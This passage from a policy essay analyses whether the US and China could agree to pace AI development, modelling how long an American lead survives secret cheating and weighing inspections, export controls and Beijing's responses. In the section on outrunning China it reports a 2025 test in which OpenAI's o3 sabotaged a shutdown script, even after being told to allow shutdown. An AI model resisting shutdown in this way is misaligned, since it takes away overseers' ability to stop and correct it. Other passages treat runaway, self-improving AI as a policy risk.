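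Cold War hawks had a better objection, that detection is useless if nobody responds. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes a 1961 prediction by the strategist Fred Iklé that only the victim's reaction would deter a cheater, and that democracies might struggle to react. Another Heritage paper from the 1980s, *The Verification Issue*, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing a new missile and the Krasnoyarsk radar. The radar is a weak example, since it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. George Perkovich and James Acton, who studied how countries might abolish nuclear weapons, had very different aims but agreed with Iklé about enforcement. They wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that enforcement matters more than verification, because even perfect inspectors could not stop a country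 that had decided to break the rules.

### How long would a lead last?

Suppose American developers lead by L months, meaning that China would need L months at the normal pace of AI progress to get where the Americans are now. Both governments agree to stop. The Americans do, but China runs a secret program at a fraction f of the normal pace. The lead is gone after:

L ÷ f months

With a lead of 8 months and a secret program at 0.3 of the normal pace, that is about 27 months. Other assumptions give very different answers:

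| Pace of the secret program | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 months | 80 months | 180 months |
| 0.3 | 13 months | 27 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 7 months | 13 months | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 8 months | 18 months |

(Eighteen months is the low end of the lead that McGuire thinks tighter export controls could produce.)

Nobody has measured f. A secret program would have less compute than an open one and would find it harder to recruit. But until it caught up, it would be repeating advances that the Americans had already made, and Epoch AI notes that laboratories short of compute can partly make up for it with efficient methods. A program with a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute could therefore progress at well over a tenth of that laboratory's pace.

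An agreement might also let American developers continue at a fraction g of the normal pace, in which case the lead would last L ÷ (f − g) months. With g at 0.2, the 27 months would become 80. A compute cap with no limits on research would have some of this effect automatically, because efficiency gains would keep everyone moving at perhaps 40 to 60 percent of the normal pace, and a cheater would gain only by moving faster than that. An agreement to slow down can therefore survive more cheating than an agreement to stop, but dangerous AI would arrive sooner under it.

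Nitze's standard is about responding in time, so the model needs a response. Suppose the United States discovers the program after D months and then takes R months to get its own developers back to full speed. China, with nothing left to hide, meanwhile races at the full normal pace. The remaining American lead is:

L − (f − g) × D − (1 − g) × R

| Assumptions | L | f | g | D | R | American lead left |
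|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1.4 months |
| Detection takes two years | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 3 | China ahead by 2.2 |
| Response takes nine months | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 12 | 9 | China ahead by 4.6 |
| Americans slow down instead of stopping | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 | 3 | 4.4 months |
| Favorable to safety advocates | 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 3.8 months |
| Favorable to hawks | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 6 | China ahead by 16.4 |

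The last row probably exaggerates, because a secret program would slow down once it had passed the Americans and had nobody left to follow. But the table supports Iklé's worry. In the starting case, a month's delay in responding shrinks the lead as much as more than three months of undetected cheating. An administration would lose more by arguing for half a year over whether the evidence was good enough than by having mediocre inspectors. The United States could prepare by keeping chips, staff and legal authority ready for a restart, though Beijing might take these preparations as a sign that it planned to restart.

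The model is much less reassuring for Beijing, which starts out behind. If the United States ran the secret program, at the same 0.3 of the normal pace, its 8-month lead would grow to almost 12 months within a year. A Chinese official who feared falling further behind would therefore need earlier detection than an American official would.

### How far behind is China?

McGuire's figure of eight months matches a US government estimate from the same month. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated at that point, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

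CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with a certain ability and each task as a question with a certain difficulty, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The lag is how long ago American models were at the same level.

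The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, almost level with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. But on a non-public test of translating programs from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have prepared for, so its estimate is probably better, although it too comes from a government with a stake in the answer.

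Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to when the best American model last scored about the same. This gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models, trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, in early 2026.

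Epoch AI's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate those 8 points would take about seven months. American models had probably improved unusually quickly just before, so they gained the same number of points in less time. A lead measured in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's own figures were more mixed, with K3 beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests but Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese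 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Official testers found a much larger gap in hacking. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models turned an average of 20 of 41 known software flaws into complete attacks, while K3 managed none. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached 28.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary score put the model exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models in Epoch AI's index. K3 was impressive, but the claim that it erased the American lead is poorly supported.

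Later estimates still disagree:

- On hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).
- A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
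- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap in performance had fallen to about 3 percent. A percentage like this says little about time, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.
- On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

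All these figures compare public models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, points out that Anthropic was already using Mythos internally in February 2026, well before outsiders could. The commenter put the gap at under two months by release dates, but at about six months when counting Mythos. Chinese labs may hold models back too, though they have generally released them quickly.

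A reasonable range for L, the lead, is four to nine months. If a secret program moved at 0.3 of the normal pace, the lead would last between 13 and 30 months. The range for f, the program's speed as a fraction of the normal pace, is wider still, with plausible values that differ by a factor of six or more. A good estimate of how fast a secret program could move would therefore settle more of the argument than better measurements of the lead.

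### Where the model breaks

The model assumes steady progress, but AI progress sometimes jumps. Epoch AI's index rose 6 points a year for ordinary language models and 14 a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a secret program made a similar discovery and didn't share it, its pace might rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and an 8-month lead would last about 11 months instead of 27.

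AI that speeds up AI research would be worse, because the gains could build on each other. If the secret program started at 0.3 of the normal pace and doubled its speed every six months, it would be moving faster than the normal pace within about a year. A response that came a few months late might then never succeed. Partly for this reason, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting development before AI can automate this research. This is the hawks' strongest argument. If AI is close to automating the research, Nitze's standard offers little reassurance, because the interval between a significant violation and a decisive one could be very short.

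A thief could erase the lead in a day by copying the weights of the best American model. In a race, stolen weights lose their value within months as newer models appear, but under a freeze they would stay at the frontier indefinitely. An agreement would therefore make the weights a much more attractive target. Washington would need to protect them better before signing one, and ideally would do so even without an agreement.

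The model also measures only which country is ahead, and leaves out the risk that a cheater loses control of the AI it builds. Suppose that AI becomes uncontrollable after another 12 months of normal progress beyond today's American frontier. At 0.3 of the normal pace, a secret Chinese program would reach that point in 67 months, and a secret American one in 40. A safety advocate who trusted neither government should therefore worry more about American cheating.

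### Inspections that reassure and expose

In the model, faster detection has no downside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse the inspections that would provide it. They argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why countries make so few arms control agreements, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But the inspectors would also learn other things, such as where to aim an attack or how weak the army is.

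In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a country must be open enough that inspectors have a good enough chance of detecting a violation to deter one, but not so open that the inspectors' own government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both countries can arm.

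The theory partly supports Nitze. If inspections revealed violations and no other information, the two sides could always reach a deal, and detection would never have to be perfect, because each side would lose something it gains from the agreement by breaking it. But detection must be more likely when cheating would succeed quickly or greatly change the balance of power. Inspectors can be less strict about a limit of 100 nuclear weapons than about a total ban, since one extra bomb matters less to a country that already faces 100.

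Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it no longer had banned weapons, because Saddam Hussein feared that Washington would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that time covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most American–Soviet agreements also covered things each side could monitor from outside.

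These arms races account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since governments had other reasons to arm. Officials who dislike an agreement can always say that inspections would endanger security, but the worry is often sincere. The United States spent years demanding very intrusive inspections of Soviet missile sites, then reduced its demands in 1987 once Moscow began to accept them, partly because American agencies and weapons makers did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

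AI data centers look like a hard case for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspecting a technology with both civilian and military uses requires more information when the two uses look alike, and that sharing this information is riskier when the technology is part of many other military systems. Both conditions are increasingly true of AI, and a data center may also contain trade secrets, private data and work for intelligence agencies.

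Model weights make the problem worse because inspectors would want to examine the same files that spies would want to steal. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could look at an American missile but not take it, which made missile inspections safer.

A rough calculation shows how much risk of theft might be worth accepting in exchange for inspections. Suppose that mutual inspections would cut the time needed to detect Chinese cheating from 24 months to 6. At 0.3 of the normal pace, this saves the United States 5.4 months of its lead if China cheats. But Chinese inspectors in American data centers might steal the best weights and wipe out the entire 8-month lead. An American who thinks China is 50 percent likely to cheat should accept the inspections if the chance of theft is below about 34 percent. For someone who thinks cheating is 10 percent likely,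 the threshold is about 7 percent. So if there is going to be an agreement at all, the more someone distrusts Beijing's promises, the more reason they have to let Chinese inspectors in, although most hawks would also expect more theft.

Negotiators could reduce the risk by limiting inspectors to counting chips and measuring electricity, without access to the models. These checks would reveal less about how operators used the chips, so detection would take longer, but with an 8-month lead and a slow secret program, the United States could tolerate some delay. Companies could also keep their most valuable model weights out of the inspected buildings, though each exempt building would be another place to hide a violation.

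The warship agreements suggest going further and limiting only what outsiders can see. Satellites could monitor a ban on new data centers above, say, 400 megawatts, so neither China nor the United States would have to admit inspectors or expose its models. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that rivals can most easily make this kind of agreement. But the ban would limit buildings instead of training runs, and like a freeze on chips, it would preserve the American advantage.

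## Does pressure or reassurance make an agreement more likely?

An agreement that limited only what satellites can see would keep the United States ahead, so Beijing would need a reason to sign it. American writers who distrust Beijing disagree widely about what that reason might be. Some doubt that one exists and would outpace China in AI instead. Some would cut off China's chip supply until it wanted a deal, while others would threaten to do so unless it made one. A more patient group would set bargaining aside and encourage each country to make its own AI safer.

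### Outrunning China

Dodge and Hochberg want the US to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as quickly as possible. Their plan doesn't depend on promises from China. It assumes that the greatest danger is a rival with better AI, and that the best defense is for the US to be ahead.

That defense does not protect against an accident in an American laboratory. Dodge and Hochberg's article describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop such models from spreading, but it is also a reason for developers to spend longer on them, which a policy of maximum speed discourages.

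The plan also assumes that the United States cannot slow down without losing to China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect American pacing to let China win the race misjudge what Beijing can do. (Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, when the United States was in fact ahead.) If American developers worked at half speed while China kept to the normal pace, they would lose an eight-month lead in 16 months. That would allow time for some safety work, but not for an open-ended slowdown.

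The R Street Institute takes the milder position that the United States should talk to Beijing but not sign an agreement. It supports crisis channels and discussions of shared concerns, but worries that talks could drift into limits that only the United States would keep, because it claims AI has nothing like naval tonnage for inspectors to count. That claim is mostly wrong for very large training runs, where inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. The institute also wants the talks to avoid "verifiable metrics", which is inconsistent if its main complaint about AI agreements is that nobody can verify them.

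### Building a bigger lead first

McGuire thinks an agreement is possible, but only after a campaign of "maximum pressure". He would close every loophole through which China gets American computing power. He expects that if China were 18 to 24 months behind, it would see American AI as a grave threat and want to negotiate even modest limits on it. He argues that China would then comply because it would fear detection and retaliation.

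A longer lead would make cheating less dangerous. In the last section's starting case, a year of secret Chinese work and a three-month American response cut an 8-month lead to 1.4 months. They would cut an 18-month lead to 11.4 months.

McGuire does not say how long it would take to build such a lead. Suppose that tighter controls slow Chinese developers to a fraction c of the normal pace while the Americans keep going at full speed. The lead then grows by 1 − c months every month, and the wait is:

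(target lead − 8) ÷ (1 − c) months

| Chinese pace under tighter controls | Wait for an 18-month lead | Wait for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 20 months | 32 months |
| 0.75 | 40 months | 64 months |

Nobody knows c, but there are estimates of what tighter controls would do to China's supply of computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by a research firm that specializes in China, compares a policy of selling China access to American chips with one of strict enforcement. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies:

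| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access to American chips | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium estimates that strict controls would double the 2027 computing gap, from sixfold to twelvefold, but that might delay Chinese developers by only a few months. The computing used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with half as much as it would otherwise have had is about five months behind, or closer to three if better methods make up part of the shortage. An eight-month lead would become 11 to 13 months. Even a 17-fold gap would add only about five to eight months to the lead. This crude calculation probably understates the effect, because a shortage of chips also slows experiments, but McGuire's figure of 18 months still looks ambitious.

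American developers would also have to race while the US lead grew. If AI might escape control within the next two or three years, the United States could build dangerous systems before negotiations began. Rhodium thinks AI that can build its own successors without human help is not yet possible but may be near.

Rhodium describes another use for pressure, which it associates with Anthropic and many technology hawks. They argue that if frontier AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if export controls slow China down too. If controls held Chinese developers to half speed, American developers could also drop to half speed and stay eight months ahead, without a treaty or inspections. But the lead would then stop growing. Washington can therefore use the slowdown in China to make room for safety or to gain leverage by extending its lead, and McGuire's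 plan does the latter.

### Would a leader that far ahead accept limits?

McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in the negotiations he hopes for. It is therefore unclear why Washington would agree to limit its own developers, or keep to the limits later. American companies would be a year and a half ahead in a technology he expects to become the largest driver of the world economy.

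The leading country has some reason for restraint, because it has the most powerful models and is the most likely to lose control of one. But a country with an 18-month lead could slow down without an agreement. It would need one mainly to keep other countries from later building equally dangerous models, and that agreement would restrict those countries most. Beijing might reasonably see it as a rule that would make American dominance permanent.

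The historical evidence for McGuire's plan is mixed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors and lose its veto over punishments for violations while the Americans still had their weapons. It refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

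Two other cases are more encouraging, because they show that countries sometimes accept limits whether they are ahead or behind. The United States accepted the naval limits of 1922 although it could have outbuilt Japan, partly because battleships were expensive. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles when it and the United States signed the test ban in 1963. But the test ban left the Soviet Union free to build more missiles and catch up, which McGuire would not want an AI agreement to allow.

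### Threatening to throttle

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries, a bargain their subtitle describes as "trade throttling for pacing". They had already argued for international collaboration over an AI race in March 2025, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025), and have since added the threat.

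A threat of this kind works differently from maximum pressure. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if the United States holds back, China gets 3 points by racing and 0 by holding back. If the United States races, China gets −2 by racing and −5 by holding back. If China loses 4 points to export controls whatever it does, all four numbers fall by 4 and racing is still the better choice. But if China loses the 4 points only when it races, racing gives it −1 or −6 while holding back still gives it 0 or −5, so holding back is better whatever the United States does.

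The pressure McGuire proposes is mostly unconditional. His plan includes reprisals for cheating, but only after an agreement exists. Until then, he wants to close all the loopholes and keep export controls out of the talks, so Beijing could not get relief by slowing its developers.

The throttling strategy also leaves the United States with a reason to race. Once China is sure to hold back, the United States gets 3 points instead of 0 by racing, and China ends up in the second place it refused to accept. A Chinese threat of the same size would solve this by penalizing the United States, too, if it raced. China could use its hold over rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. Hawks usually treat that hold as an obstacle, but it might make an American promise to slow down believable.

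Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it would withdraw the threat if China complied. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese officials have watched American controls tighten under both Democratic and Republican administrations, and that some members of Congress want to write tougher ones into law. If Beijing expects the restrictions to come anyway, it gains nothing by complying.

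Sheehan objects to trading chips for safety for a different reason. He argues that safety work requires a sustained desire to solve hard problems, so a government that does it as a grudging concession will do it badly. This is persuasive for testing and safeguards, but it matters much less for a compute cap, because a developer can obey a limit it resents just as well as one it believes in.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, recommended that the United States compete hard with China on everything except weaponized and runaway AI, a limit he calls a "competition floor" in Townhall. The competition would include tighter export controls. For the two excepted risks, he asked for one sentence acknowledging the shared danger and one official on each side with the authority to set up the arrangements. Bessent and He Lifeng have since filled roughly those roles, and the two governments have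 agreed to an incident channel.

Beall's plan assumes that competition and runaway AI can be kept apart. But unrestrained competition leaves laboratories less time to check their models, which can cause the accidents the floor is meant to address. The floor would therefore be more useful for responding to an escaped model than for preventing one.

### How Beijing has responded since 2022

These strategies make different predictions about how China reacts to pressure, and there are now four years of evidence:

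| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complained to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Restricted slightly weaker chips designed to get around the first rules | Required permits for graphite exports three days later; agreed to AI talks the next month |
| December 2024 | Restricted advanced memory and blacklisted about 140 companies | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
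| September 2025 | Extended its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the H200 chip for a 25 percent share of revenue | Reportedly limited purchases |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Threatened countermeasures; went ahead with a summit |

Beijing has not offered to limit its own AI in response to US export controls, though the controls may have helped persuade it to talk. Beall reports that every Chinese official and expert he met complained about export controls and related measures, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. That is decent evidence that the controls hurt, but people who want relief from a policy will naturally suggest changing the subject. Beall also writes that the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing "because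 there was no leverage". By then, two major rounds of chip controls were already in force. If they provided no leverage, it is hard to be confident that further rounds will.

Export controls have probably strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes how this works. One Beijing development zone refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it doesn't, and Hangzhou has a similar 10-point difference. When foreign chips become scarce, more companies take the subsidized option and adapt their software to it, which makes it expensive to switch back. They then depend more on the state and have more reason to do what it wants.

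Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan the next year, so the controls cannot have created the ambition. But they gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to share it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* even says the controls "turbocharged" the drive.

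Beijing's cool response to the H200 fits this pattern. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, reports that when Trump opened sales of the chip, Chinese authorities planned to restrict some purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies. Chinese companies were keener and ordered more than two million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

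This evidence does not refute McGuire, because Sun says the loop would break if Chinese chips became too poor to train competitive models. Sun says this had not happened by May 2026, and McGuire wants to make it happen. They therefore disagree mainly about whether tighter controls can outpace Chinese chipmaking. The controls might do so for a while. According to Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, China's newest machines for printing circuits are not ready for mass production, though American and allied companies are speeding up their progress by servicing equipment in China. If Washington stopped the servicing, McGuire's lead would become more plausible. Rhodium's two figures for 2030 under strict controls show how much depends on this.

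Retaliation has been Beijing's most effective response. China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. After Beijing expanded its controls on them in October 2025, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Freymann (2025), in *It's Time for Avalanche Decoupling*, described at the time how China held firm, investors took fright, and the administration began to back down. On 30 October each government agreed to suspend its latest restrictions for a year. McGuire thought the freeze helped China catch up more than it helped the United States, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

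The episode weakens the case for maximum pressure, which requires Washington to keep up the pressure while US factories run short of magnets. It slightly strengthens the case for bargaining, because two governments that did not trust each other agreed to lift restrictions in exchange, and each could easily see whether the other had complied. But they only returned to their positions of a few weeks earlier. Neither gave up anything it had held for long, whereas a pacing deal would require both to do so.

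### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that Rhodium calls the biggest tightening of Trump's second term. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was therefore involved in both the pressure and the AI dialogue.

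Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three main changes:

- Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips for data centers that sell "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- They also need one for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American and meets certain conditions.
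- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The first change would also help verification if applicants had to tell Washington how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

Beijing objected within a day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. The rule took effect anyway, on the day the presidents met. They still agreed to maintain the trade truce due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance.

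So tighter controls did not stop the two governments from talking, which counts against the view that Washington has to choose between pressure and dialogue. They didn't produce a Chinese offer either, though three days was hardly long enough for one, and Beijing may still retaliate. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), others thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi's position had improved.

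Rhodium expects the United States to continue without a clear choice between strict controls and selling access, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. From McGuire's point of view, that could be worse than either policy. Beijing would keep building its own chip industry, and Washington would never get the lead that was supposed to push China into an agreement.

### Steps that need little trust

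Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and the Center for American Progress would begin with measures that each government has its own reasons to take. Each government would regulate its own developers. Experts would compare ways of testing and containing dangerous models, researchers would publish more of their safety work, and officials would warn each other about serious incidents. If one government discovered that the other had done less than claimed, it would have lost little, because it would have wanted most of these measures anyway.

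Sheehan thinks such talks can show whether Chinese officials understand a risk, because people who have built a test for it can answer detailed questions that usually stump people who have merely said they take it "very seriously". He doesn't expect the talks to show whether the officials are honest. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They argue that the two governments each already favored the policy and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

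The exchanges could still help a rival build better AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, which began in 1953 and spread nuclear technology and training for peaceful purposes. Some of it ended up in weapons programs. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Similarly, a good test of whether an AI model can design a pathogen may contain hints about how to make the model better at designing one. Sheehan accepts that there is a fine line between sharing safety work and helping a rival's AI become more capable. He thinks a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, for example, is worth sharing even with an adversary. When a technique looks riskier, he would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

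A more basic problem is that none of this slows either country's AI development. Better information about a rival's safety tests would not change either government's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, though it could help reassure them in the stag hunt.

Pressure can undermine this kind of reassurance, because a country that expects to lose more by falling behind needs more confidence before it holds back. Thorbecke similarly wrote in a column carried by Jewish World Review that the task is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. The November rule makes that harder because Washington used the phrase "super intelligence" in the titles of both its safety dialogue with China and the rule, which cuts off China's access to rented chips.

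The Center for American Progress goes further than the others by proposing to put pacing on the agenda. It argues that important groups may not work on the details until the American or Chinese government treats pacing as at least a possibility. Bessent could call pacing a possibility without lifting any export controls, and an agreement would then be closer to ready if an accident changed either government's mind.
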